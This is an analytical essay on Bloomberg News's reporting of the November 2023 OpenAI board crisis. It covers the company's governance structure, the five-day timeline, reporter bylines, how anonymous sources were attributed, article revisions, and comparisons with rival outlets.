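# Bloomberg News Reporting on the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis

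## The five days at OpenAI and the Bloomberg reporters who covered them

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Late on the following Tuesday, it agreed to take him back. The directors explained very little in public, so most of what outsiders learned during those five days came from journalists with sources inside the dispute. Bloomberg News, the news agency of the financial data company Bloomberg L.P., steadily published such reports, most of which relied on unnamed sources. Readers need to know who had power over whom at OpenAI to judge those reports.

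### Why the board could fire Altman and the investors could not stop it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could accept investment. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the organisation's mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity.

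In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) traced the chain of control. The nonprofit owned a small company that ran OpenAI LP as its general partner, while the investors only supplied money. The same company managed a further subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, two levels below the nonprofit, where Microsoft held its minority share. The operating agreement of OpenAI LLC advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

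*Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), a Bloomberg report that *Fortune* republished, put the amount Microsoft had put into OpenAI at $13 billion. That money gave Microsoft no vote on the board. Investors at most startups get a board seat, but OpenAI's did not, as The Economist explained in *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The venture capital firms were in a weaker position still. *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported that they had bought in through tender offers, organised purchases of existing shares, here mostly from employees. Mathews also reviewed investment documents and found no sign of a "key man" clause, the usual protection for investors when a named executive leaves. Microsoft did have practical leverage, because OpenAI trained and ran its models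 entirely in Microsoft's data centres. When Bloomberg and others wrote that weekend of investors "pressing" the board, the pressure consisted of money, computing power and job offers.

Altman had presented this arrangement as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, as quoted in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023).

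The board had six members in early November. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other members, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in the year, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday (2023).

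Under bylaws from January 2016 a majority of directors could add or remove a director. Four is the smallest majority of six, so the three independents could not have acted without Sutskever. With him, they removed Altman as chief executive and took both Altman and Brockman off the board. (OpenAI has since changed its structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has been the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, and the business is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue its stated mission.)

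### The five days, in Pacific time

- Friday 17 November: At noon Altman joined a video call with the board, minus Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. This is Brockman's account, which O'Brien (2023) relayed in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. In its public statement OpenAI (2023) gave as the reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, became interim CEO. Brockman, whom the board had expected to stay on as president, resigned within hours.
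- Saturday 18 November: Investors began to press for Altman's return, and talks with the board followed. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted because of malfeasance.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's headquarters by midday. In the evening the talks collapsed, and the board replaced Murati with a second interim CEO, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.
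- Monday 20 November: Staff published the employee letter, in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed it, by the count in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, another republished Bloomberg report. Sutskever signed too, and apologised in public for his part in the firing.
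- Tuesday 21 November: Altman negotiated with D'Angelo, among others. Late in the evening OpenAI announced an agreement in principle: Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the one director who stayed.

The Associated Press dated Microsoft's offer to Monday, while Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* dated it to Sunday. Both are right, because it was still Sunday in California and already Monday in New York. The two men never became Microsoft employees, although several outlets wrote that they had been "hired". Nadella conceded on television on Monday that they had not formally joined the company. On 29 November, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft ‘Non-Voting Observer’ Status*, Microsoft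 obtained an observer seat, which let it attend board meetings without a vote.

### The Bloomberg team

Bylines show who wrote what. These are the main Bloomberg reports from the firing to the employee letter, with Pacific dates:

| Date | Subject | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | The firing | Rachel Metz |
| 17 November | The disputes behind the firing | Hannah Miller, Brad Stone, Shirin Ghaffary, Ashlee Vance |
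| 18 November | Pressure from Microsoft and other investors | Emily Chang, Ashlee Vance, Edward Ludlow, Dina Bass |
| 19 November | The deadlock in the talks | Emily Chang, Edward Ludlow, Rachel Metz, Dina Bass |
| 19 November | The conflict over OpenAI's mission | Max Chafkin, Rachel Metz |
| 19 November | Murati's plan to rehire Altman and Brockman | Ashlee Vance, Dina Bass, Edward Ludlow, Emily Chang |
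| 20 November | The employee letter | Ashlee Vance, Edward Ludlow, Vlad Savov |

Vance and Ludlow have the most bylines on the seven reports, with four each. Chang, Bass and Metz have three each. Chang, Ludlow and Bass shared the byline on all three reports about efforts to bring Altman back that weekend. Chang and Ludlow were also presenters on Bloomberg's television channel. Bass covered Microsoft, Metz and Ghaffary covered artificial intelligence, and Vance was a feature writer who had published a biography of Elon Musk. Stone was the senior editor for technology. Miller's name comes first on the long Friday-night account of the disputes, the only one of the seven reports on which Miller, Stone or Ghaffary has a byline. Katie Roof covered venture capital for Bloomberg, including the firms that had invested in OpenAI, but she has no byline on any of the seven.

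Four reporters shared the byline on Bloomberg's Friday-night account, and a note at the end thanked five more for their help, including Chang and Metz. The byline doesn't show which reporter spoke to which source. The information about Nadella may have come through Bass, but Bloomberg never said so. Metz and Bass continued to cover the story after Altman's return. In December, Metz reported on the lawyers OpenAI had picked to investigate the firing, and Bass reported on regulators' questions about Microsoft's investment.

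### What "people with knowledge of the matter" tells a reader

An unnamed source is a person whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish, whereas the reporter may not know who an anonymous tipster is. Readers can still learn something from how the source is described, such as whether there was one source ("a person") or more ("people"). "Direct knowledge" suggests that the source took part in the events or saw the documents, while "familiar with the matter" can include someone who heard about them from a participant.

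Bloomberg's Friday-night account, *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023), attributed its description of what Altman and the directors had clashed over to "a person with direct knowledge of the matter", so the central explanation of the firing came from one person. Two days later, Chang and colleagues varied the attribution from claim to claim. "Several people" told them that Taylor would be on the new board, "some of the people" described Nadella's part in the talks, and "a person with knowledge of the discussions" listed the executives on Altman's side. Readers can use these attributions to compare how well sourced the claims within a single article are.

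Readers can't tell from the phrase which side a source was on. That weekend Altman's allies, the investors, Microsoft and the directors were all bargaining with one another, and each camp stood to gain from a story that made its preferred outcome look inevitable. "People" could mean two members of the same camp or two opponents. But when reporters attribute a plan to people familiar with someone's thinking, as Chang and colleagues did with Altman's, they have usually spoken to friends or advisers, and occasionally to that person.

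Documents are more reliable evidence. Bloomberg's reporters read Lightcap's Saturday memo themselves, and Bloomberg Law's *The Coups and Concessions That Brought Altman Back to OpenAI* (2023) includes a Slack message from Murati to the whole company that Bloomberg had also seen. These documents show what Lightcap and Murati wrote, but not whether they were right, and someone with a view of the dispute chose to share each one.

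### Revisions, summaries and licensed copies

Bloomberg sells news mainly to traders and other subscribers who act on it within seconds, so its reporters publish a few paragraphs as soon as they have a fact they trust. They then rewrite the article under the same web address, often with a new headline, as more sources and companies respond and rivals publish. Bloomberg Law carries the Friday-night account under a second headline, *Silicon Valley Boardroom Coup Leads to Ouster of an AI Champion* (2023), with a time of 12:18 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday. The Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, had already saved the article at 7:57 on Friday evening, so the printed time must belong to a revision. The gap is wider for the piece by Chafkin and Metz, Bloomberg Law's *The Doomed Mission Behind Sam Altman’s Shock Ouster From OpenAI* (2023). It has a "(3)" after the headline, evidently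 an update number, and a time of noon on Monday, almost twenty hours after the Internet Archive first saved the article.

Bloomberg's Saturday article on investor pressure survives in at least two versions, which give different impressions of what Bloomberg knew that day and which outlets had the details first. NDTV's *OpenAI Investors Press Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO* appears to carry the earlier version. It reports that some investors "are in talks with" Microsoft about reinstating Altman, and it attributes the involvement of the investment firm Tiger Global to one person. Gulf News' *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman* carries a fuller version, in which Microsoft is a partner in the campaign and "is working with" the investors, including Tiger Global. This version attributes the information to "the people" and adds that *Forbes* and The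 Verge had reported some of the details first.

Both texts are licensed copies, meaning Bloomberg articles that another outlet republished under agreement. Many people read the coverage this way today because Bloomberg's own site is behind a paywall. An outlet may keep the version it first received or replace it when Bloomberg sends a new one. The Japan Times (2023) has only the later opening of the Saturday article. Copies can also lose reporters' names and publication times. The Canadian channel BNN Bloomberg credited the Friday-night account only to "Bloomberg News", and one saved copy of its Monday report on the investors gives the time only as "10m ago".

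Other outlets spread Bloomberg's findings by summarising them. On Tuesday Reuters, in *OpenAI board, Altman in talks for return of former CEO* (2023), gave a two-sentence summary of a Bloomberg report on Altman's talks with D'Angelo, and newspapers as far away as Malaysia printed it. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, similarly summarised Bloomberg's Saturday report for *Fortune*. Bloomberg also relayed other outlets' reporting, and that weekend ran a short item on what The Information, a technology news site, had learned about Altman's possible return. A claim could thus appear in a dozen places within the hour and still depend on the same two or three people, so the number of outlets carrying it did not show how many sources had confirmed it.

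For some reports, the public copies are not enough to establish the original wording or the exact time of publication. For example, *Fortune*'s copy of Sunday's article on the deadlock, from 1:24 p.m. Pacific time, opens with executives and investors "racing" to get Altman reinstated. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blogger's running log of quotations, has a flatter opening in which their "efforts" had reached an impasse, but gives no time for it. The Internet Archive had already saved the article at 12:35 p.m., so Bloomberg published it at least 49 minutes before the time on *Fortune*'s copy. Rival newsrooms were sometimes only minutes apart that weekend, so a gap that large can decide who gets credit for a scoop.

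## What Bloomberg reported, and on what basis

### The explanation of the firing

Bloomberg's Friday-night account grew over the evening, and its claims changed. The shortest text, NDTV's *What Led To Sam Altman's Ouster From OpenAI* (2023), seems to be the earliest. It cites one "person familiar with the matter", who described disagreements between Altman and the board, Sutskever in particular, over AI safety, the speed of development and commercialisation. Bloomberg also reported that Sutskever had formed a team in July to bring future "super intelligent" systems under control. About a month before the firing, it said, Sutskever had lost some responsibilities, which it put down to friction with Altman and Brockman, and had then appealed to the board and won over some of its members. Neither this text nor the long version cites even an anonymous source for the demotion or the appeal, though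 the long version adds that Toner was one of the directors Sutskever won over.

The Japan Times (2023) ran what appears to be the next version of the story, which adds Altman's fundraising. According to a person who knew the investment proposal, Altman wanted tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a startup that would make AI chips to compete with Nvidia. Altman was also courting Masayoshi Son, the chairman of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, for a hardware company with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Bloomberg wrote that these ambitions "may have also played a role" in the firing.

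Bloomberg dropped the "may have" in the long version, writing that board members "also contended with Altman's entrepreneurial ambitions". It reported that Sutskever and his allies disliked Altman raising money on the strength of OpenAI's name, and worried that the new companies might not share its governance model. Bloomberg attributed this to "the person" without making clear which one. The last person mentioned is the one who knew about the investment proposal, but the claim is about what directors felt. *Sam Altman’s Ousting and Possible Return to OpenAI*, Bloomberg's weekend summary, later restored the hedge, saying the board "may have been put off".

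Bloomberg reported that the news had "blindsided" Nadella and that he was furious, citing "someone with direct knowledge of his thinking". In its weekend articles, Bloomberg repeated "blindsided", citing several people, but did not mention that he was furious.

The central claim, about the clash over safety and speed, gained sources less transparently. On Friday, Bloomberg attributed it to one person. On Sunday, its reporters twice mentioned the clash as background without citing a source. The South China Morning Post copy of Monday's report on the employee letter attributes nearly the same sentence as Friday's to "people with knowledge of the matter". Bloomberg didn't explain the change. Perhaps others had confirmed the claim by then, or perhaps an editor had combined several sources into one phrase.

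On Friday night, Bloomberg also quoted the board's charge that Altman had not been "consistently candid", but gave no example. Bloomberg (2023) did not report until 8 December that directors had worried they couldn't supervise a chief executive who wasn't always fully transparent.

### The chip venture

On Sunday morning Ludlow and Vance (2023) published a separate article on the fundraising, *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East*, citing "people familiar with the matter" where Friday's report had cited one person. The project was code-named Tigris. Altman planned to make tensor processing units, chips designed for heavy AI workloads, which would compete with Nvidia's chips and lower the cost of running ChatGPT. He had discussed the chip and hardware ventures with SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala and others. People familiar with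 the matter said Microsoft was also interested in backing the chip company. Microsoft declined to comment.

Bloomberg qualified how far the plan had progressed, reporting that the company did not yet exist and that talks with investors were at an early stage. Fewer people supported two of the details. One person told Bloomberg that SoftBank and others had hoped to join the tender offer but ended up on a waiting list for a later deal. Two people said that Altman had meanwhile urged investors to consider the new ventures. If both details are right, OpenAI's chief executive was pitching his own projects while investors waited to buy OpenAI shares, which would help explain why directors minded.

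Ludlow and Vance wrote that the side ventures "added complexity to an already strained relationship with the board", but gave no source. This was the third wording in two days, after "may have also played a role" and "contended with". Bloomberg never reported that the chip venture was the reason for the firing.

### Saturday: the investors and the Lightcap memo

The Edge Singapore's *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft and other investors to restore Altman* has the full text of Saturday's report. "People with knowledge of the matter" told Bloomberg that Microsoft, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were working to reinstate Altman and replace the board. The directors had considered stepping down but were "currently balking". Taylor was "one contender" on a list of possible directors that the investors were reviewing, and he did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. "Some of the people"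 described Altman as open to returning if the company changed how it was governed, while "several people" mentioned a new venture as the alternative. Bloomberg said the situation was "fluid" and no plan was final.

Bloomberg reported, without citing a source, that Thrive had not yet wired the money for the tender offer and had made clear to OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did next. Thrive declined to comment. The threat was serious because employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. In its weekend summary, Bloomberg added that hundreds of millions of dollars of private trades in OpenAI shares were on hold or cancelled, according to people familiar with the matter. One person also told Bloomberg that Microsoft had received only a few minutes' notice of the firing. By Wednesday, Bloomberg was repeating this as fact, without attribution.

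Lightcap's memo to staff was the first internal document in the coverage, and it seemed to conflict with Friday's explanation. Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and anything in the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" as the reason for the decision. He attributed it to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Bloomberg continued to print both accounts, which can both be true because directors can disagree with a chief executive about how fast to build AI without finding fault with the company's safety practices.

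Bloomberg's Sunday evening article, *OpenAI’s Murati Aims to Re-Hire Altman, Brockman After Exits*, paraphrased Lightcap as saying that safety "was not the primary reason" for the firing. That phrasing allows that safety was a secondary reason, which the memo's wording does not obviously do. Lightcap did not witness the decision himself. He wrote that it "took us all by surprise" and that he had since questioned the board about it.

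### Sunday: the impasse and the two searches

By early Sunday afternoon, Chang and colleagues were reporting that the talks had stalled over the makeup and role of the board, citing people familiar with the negotiations. The article's boldest claim, that the directors had "agreed in principle to step down" but had so far refused to do so officially, has no attribution of its own. The sentence before it cites sources on what Altman wanted, so a reader has to assume that the same people also knew what the directors had conceded. An agreement in principle is also hard to check, because a negotiator for Altman could sincerely report one when a director remembered only discussing the idea.

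Bloomberg's confidence that Taylor would join the new board changed quickly. On Saturday it called him "one contender". On Sunday, citing several people, it reported that he "will be on the new board". By Tuesday, again citing multiple people, it said he "could" serve on it.

Bloomberg relied on a single source for its report that Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wanted the board to resign. The report was one of the most damaging for the directors, who had made Murati interim CEO two days earlier. Bloomberg got better evidence of Murati's role that evening, when "people with direct knowledge of the matter" said she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman, in roles still to be decided, and was negotiating with D'Angelo, who represented the board.

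The same article cited a different source, "a person with direct knowledge of the search," who said the directors were looking for a chief executive of their own and had approached at least two prominent technology executives. Bloomberg added that the directors might not find anyone suitable, but they appointed Shear within hours.

On Monday Bloomberg retold the episode in firmer terms. Its earlier wording, "reached out to at least two" executives, became "offered Altman's old job to several" in its report on the investors, which cited no source for the claim. In the South China Morning Post copy of the employee-letter report, one person who asked for anonymity to discuss "private deliberations" said Shear won the directors over because he had recognised the threats that AI presents.

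### Monday: people who gave their names

More of Monday's evidence was public. Bloomberg quoted the employee letter and credited *Wired* with reporting on it earlier. The letter is good evidence of what the staff demanded, but weaker evidence that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them, because the staff were describing an assurance that someone else had made.

Nadella spoke on camera that day. Jones (2023), in *Fortune*, identified the interviewer as Bloomberg's Emily Chang. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Signals Willingness to Have Altman Rejoin OpenAI* (2023) quoted Nadella as saying, "Irrespective of where Sam is, he's working with Microsoft." He also said the board had not told him of anything Altman did "other than some breakdown in communications", Lightcap's phrase from Saturday.

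The interview allows a partial check on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. People familiar with Microsoft's thinking had told Bloomberg that the company would accept Altman's return to OpenAI only if the board resigned and OpenAI's governance changed. Nadella publicly confirmed that he was open to the return and wanted governance changes, but Bloomberg's article on the interview does not report him calling for the directors to resign. As Jones noted, he also left it unclear whether Microsoft would seek seats on the board. Unnamed people went further, telling Bloomberg that Microsoft might ask for a larger role on the board and now thought the regulatory risk worth taking.

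Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was an early investor in OpenAI, also spoke on the record. He told Bloomberg that the path would be smooth if D'Angelo followed Sutskever in changing sides, and that otherwise there would be "a multi-month legal battle". In the same article, people familiar with investors' thinking said some investors were already considering lawsuits.

Bloomberg's wording on the tender offer had softened since Saturday. Thrive was now "pressing ahead", according to one person, on the assumption that Altman would return. Also citing one person, Bloomberg reported that some investors might write down their OpenAI holdings to zero. In the text carried by the South China Morning Post, the reporters commented that this "seemed designed to pressure the board to resign". Bloomberg rarely told readers what an investor might hope to achieve with a threat, and the same comment would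 have applied on Saturday to the money Thrive had not sent.

Late on Monday Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in the morning. She gave no detail on how much contact the staff had with Altman. Bloomberg reviewed the memo, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) added the material to a *Financial Times* article.

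### Tuesday: the talks reopen

Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023) has the most finely graded sourcing of the week:

| Claim | Bloomberg's attribution |
|---|---|
| Altman, Shear and at least one director, D'Angelo, are negotiating | "people with knowledge of the matter" |
| Until Monday the directors largely refused to engage with Altman | "several people" |
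| Altman would return as chief executive | "one person" |
| Altman might sit on a transitional board | "one of the people" |
| The venture firm Sequoia Capital is working with the other investors | "another person" |
| Brian Chesky, chief executive of Airbnb, represents Altman; Shear represents D'Angelo and the board | "people with knowledge of the matter" |
| Shear will leave unless the board explains the firing in writing | "people familiar with the matter" |

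Bloomberg's main caveat was that the talks "may not come to fruition", and it presented the transitional board as only one scenario. According to a note at the end of the article, Bloomberg added the negotiators' names in an update. Taylor was playing "more of a neutral role", according to the same sources.

Bloomberg got the claim about Shear indirectly. People familiar with the matter said Shear had told "people close to OpenAI" that he didn't plan to stay if the board couldn't clearly set out its reasons in writing. The account puts Shear in an odd position, because he was negotiating on behalf of directors whose reasons he didn't know. Four days after it first published an explanation for the firing, Bloomberg described an "information vacuum" around it.

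### The deal as Bloomberg reported it

OpenAI announced Altman's return and the new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo on X. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for the terms of the agreement, which appear in *Sam Altman to return as CEO at OpenAI*, InvestmentNews' licensed copy of its report. A person familiar with the negotiations said the new board was temporary and its main task was to choose up to nine new directors. Altman had agreed to stay off it at first "in order to get the deal done". A different person told Bloomberg that he had also accepted an internal investigation into the conduct that led to his firing.

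Bloomberg was more tentative about Microsoft, citing one person who said the company would get at least an observer on the new board and might also get full seats. Bloomberg also wrote that the parties were still deciding which members besides D'Angelo would stay, although OpenAI had already announced a board without the other three. That sentence may be left over from an earlier draft. Bloomberg disclosed in the article that Summers, one of the new directors, was a paid contributor to Bloomberg Television.

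### Who could have known

Which camp each unnamed source belonged to is a matter of inference, but one can ask who was in a position to know each fact at first hand:

| Fact | People placed to know it |
|---|---|
| What Altman and Sutskever disagreed about | The directors, and senior staff close to either man |
| Nadella's anger on Friday | Nadella's colleagues and advisers |
| The scale of the chip venture | Altman's associates, and the investors he approached |
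| Thrive's unsent money | Thrive, and OpenAI's executives |
| The directors' agreement in principle to resign | The directors, and whoever was negotiating with them |
| Murati's plan to rehire Altman | Murati, D'Angelo, Altman, Brockman and their advisers |
| The board's search for a chief executive | The directors, the candidates, and anyone they consulted |
| Why the directors chose Shear | The directors and Shear |
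| Altman's concession on a board seat | Negotiators on both sides |

Most of the claims from Saturday to Monday could have come from executives, investors and Microsoft, who wanted Altman back. Some, such as Microsoft's conditions and the lawsuits investors were considering, could hardly have come from anyone else. Such sources would also explain why the articles describe the directors mainly as the other side saw them, balking, conceding or refusing, and hardly ever give their case. In its reports on the talks, Bloomberg mentioned asking only one of the four directors, D'Angelo, for comment. Microsoft, Thrive and OpenAI officially declined to comment, but people inside them could still have talked privately.

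Whoever gave Bloomberg Friday's explanation knew what Sutskever and his allies resented about the chip venture, so that person had probably heard it from them or was one of them. Reporting on the board's search for a chief executive and its reasons for choosing Shear also required knowledge that Altman's side would not normally have had. These details don't prove that a director talked to Bloomberg, though. An executive who had turned down the job would also have had "direct knowledge of the search", and may well have been a friend of Altman's.

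## How rival outlets reported the same events

Bloomberg's main competitors during the crisis were the technology news sites The Information and The Verge, along with *Forbes*, Axios, Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*. Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist, also posted findings directly on X. A fair comparison with Bloomberg has to judge speed, accuracy and openness about uncertainty separately, because the first report can be wrong and a reporter who admits not knowing something can look slower than one who guesses.

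### Saturday: the campaign to reinstate Altman

The Verge reported on Saturday afternoon that the directors were discussing Altman's return with him. A Wisconsin radio station posted Reuters' one-sentence summary of the scoop, *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (Kaur, 2023), at 4:57 p.m. If that is Central time, The Verge had published by 2:57 p.m. Pacific.

Bloomberg's report on investor pressure probably came soon afterwards. *Turmoil at OpenAI*, the running log of the crisis by Heath, Davis and their colleagues at The Verge, lists it as a new development after their own scoop and before an entry about a 5 p.m. deadline that had passed. The log gives no times, and a shorter first version of Bloomberg's article could have appeared earlier. The *Forbes* report has no time either, so it isn't clear whether *Forbes* or The Verge published first. Bloomberg credits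 both with reporting "some of the details" before it did, but doesn't specify which details.

*Forbes* reported how investors hoped to get Sam Altman reinstated. Slashdot's *OpenAI Investors Plot Last-Minute Push With Microsoft To Reinstate Sam Altman* preserves long extracts from the article. Four sources described the effort, and one laid out a "playbook": a revolt by senior researchers, a lawsuit from investors, and Microsoft withholding computing credits. The staff revolt followed on Monday, when Bloomberg also reported that investors were considering lawsuits. *Forbes* also predicted that D'Angelo would probably have to leave along with Sutskever, but D'Angelo kept a seat on the board.

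Bloomberg added names and financial details, including Tiger Global, Taylor and a payment Thrive had not sent, and reported that Nadella had promised to support Altman whatever he did next. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* also reported that Microsoft and Thrive were helping to "orchestrate" Altman's return. The surviving text of that article quotes someone who spoke on Sunday, so it can't establish what the *Journal*'s reporters knew on Saturday.

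The *Times* was more exact about its sources. In *Sam Altman is said to be discussing return to OpenAI*, Metz, Isaac and Griffith cited two people on the talks, six on the pressure from investors and Altman's supporters, and one for the claim that Microsoft was leading that pressure. They credited The Verge and warned that there was "no guarantee" Altman would be reinstated. At Reuters, Tong, Hu and Dastin relied on one person "briefed on the matter", who said Altman was talking to OpenAI's executives rather than its directors.

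These reports cite many sources in total, but nobody outside the newsrooms knows how many different people they were. An investor who spoke to *Forbes* could also have spoken to the *Times*. In a copy of the *Financial Times* report on Today in the Markets, one of three people briefed on the discussions is "a leading investor in OpenAI", who was confident of removing the board before the weekend was over. The board was still in place on Monday. If that investor, or others who wanted the same outcome, spoke to several outlets, each outlet could have honestly reported multiple sources and still made the same mistake.

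Agreement between outlets is stronger evidence when their sources have opposing interests or their reporters have seen the same document. Lightcap's memo is an example of a shared document. Axios had it first, according to both The Verge's log and *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023), and the *Journal* quoted the same sentences.

Credit lines help establish the order of publication, but they mainly reflect what a writer had read. On Sunday, The Verge credited the *Times* with reporting Altman's plan for chips to rival Nvidia's and Bloomberg only with reporting the code name Tigris, although Bloomberg had described the chip plan in its Friday-night account.

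### Sunday: a disputed promise and two rival plans

By Saturday evening The Verge had reported that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and bring back Altman but had then "waffled". Bloomberg did not report an agreement in principle until Sunday, about a day later. Both outlets may have heard the claim from the same negotiator on Altman's side, so Bloomberg's unattributed version may not be independent confirmation.

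A later part of *Turmoil at OpenAI*, The Verge's log by Porter, Heath, Patel and their colleagues, attributed a "hard deadline" of 5 p.m. on Sunday to a source close to Altman. The Verge had also heard that mass resignations would follow if Saturday's deadline passed without a deal, but it passed, the talks continued, and Altman set another. Both reports may have been accurate about what Altman's side was threatening, but the description of the source gave readers a reason to doubt that his side would carry out the threat.

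The Information was ahead of Bloomberg earlier on Sunday, when it reported that OpenAI's executives were pushing for Altman's reinstatement. That evening, according to Robison (2023) in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*, Bloomberg reported that Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman "minutes before" The Information reported Shear's appointment. Capital Brief's *Altman will not return to OpenAI, Emmett Shear to be interim CEO* lists the two reports in the same order.

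The exact times are harder to establish. Robison's article is timestamped 8:55 p.m. Pacific, but its photo caption still describes Murati as planning to rehire Altman, so the article may have started as a summary of Bloomberg's report alone. ChainCatcher's *OpenAI's interim CEO Mira Murati plans to rehire former CEO Sam Altman* (2023), a short summary for cryptocurrency readers, is timestamped 12:26 on 20 November, without a time zone. If that is China time, Bloomberg had published by 8:26 p.m. Pacific on 19 November. No reliable exact time is available for The Information's report.

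Bloomberg was the first to report, correctly, that Murati planned to bring Altman back. But people who read only the headline would have expected him to return to OpenAI, when the board was about to announce someone else. The body of the article was better because it described the board's own search and said Altman's role was unclear. Patel, at The Verge, read the article and concluded that the deal appeared to be "going sideways". The Information was the first to report that the board had chosen Shear, and it was right. Reuters relayed the news later and cautioned, in the copy on GDN Online, that it "could not immediately verify" what Sutskever had reportedly told staff.

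On Monday The Information reported that Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, had turned down the job before Shear took it. Bloomberg had reported the search the previous evening, but without names. The Information then reported that Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had also turned down the job, and that the directors had proposed merging the two companies. Late on Monday Bloomberg reported, ahead of its rivals, that Shear was involved in new talks with Altman. The Verge credited Bloomberg the next day.

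### The employee letter and the deal

Bloomberg credited *Wired* with reporting the employee letter before it did. Swisher also reported it very early, and it is unclear which of the two was first without the times of their reports. Engadget's *Sam Altman will not be returning to OpenAI* gives the number of signatures as "originally" over 490, citing *Wired*, and then 505, citing Swisher, which suggests that *Wired* had the earlier list. Later counts came from *Wired* and from the *Financial Times* article in *The Irish Times*.

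| Signatures on Monday | Reported by | Share of 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Over 490 | *Wired* | 64% |
| 505 | Kara Swisher | 66% |
| 738, by 2:10 p.m. Pacific | *Wired* | 96% |
| 747, by the end of the day | *Financial Times* | 97% |

These figures are compatible, because staff were still signing. Swisher's post gave the total as "505 of 700 employees", or 72%, and its smaller estimate of the workforce explains part of the difference from later percentages. The counts also don't show how many signers intended to leave. Business Insider later quoted an employee who called the letter a bluff and said that most staff didn't really want to work for Microsoft. Another employee publicly disputed this.

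OpenAI announced the final deal on X late on Tuesday evening. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) attributed the news to the company. The Information may have reported it slightly earlier. Its name appears in the web address of Black's Capital Brief report, *Altman to return as OpenAI CEO*, although the text credits OpenAI's post. Printed times are not much help in establishing who was first. SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023) is marked 6:41 p.m. Eastern, hours before the announcement it describes, so the time must belong to an earlier draft.

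Bloomberg added the terms of Altman's return. The Verge also reported the plan for a board of up to nine members. Each outlet relied on one source for the plan, who may have been the same person. Axios called the inquiry Altman had accepted "independent", while Bloomberg called it "internal".

### Why the board acted

Bloomberg led on Friday with a clash over safety and speed. The *Times* gave a similar account that weekend, citing three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking who said he increasingly feared that Altman was paying too little attention to the dangers of AI. Sutskever also resented his reduced role at the company. These sources could explain the motives of only one of the four directors whose votes removed Altman.

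The *Journal* said it could not determine the exact reason for the firing. It reported tension over OpenAI's commercial expansion, but on Sunday it also cited a person "familiar with the board" who said that no single incident had led to the decision. The person blamed a growing loss of trust in Altman's communications and refused to give examples. This account was close to the directors' own explanation. According to the statement that Reuters could not verify that night, Sutskever had similarly told staff that Altman's behaviour undermined the company's ability to supervise AI development. Bloomberg reported almost three weeks later that directors had worried about supervising Altman.

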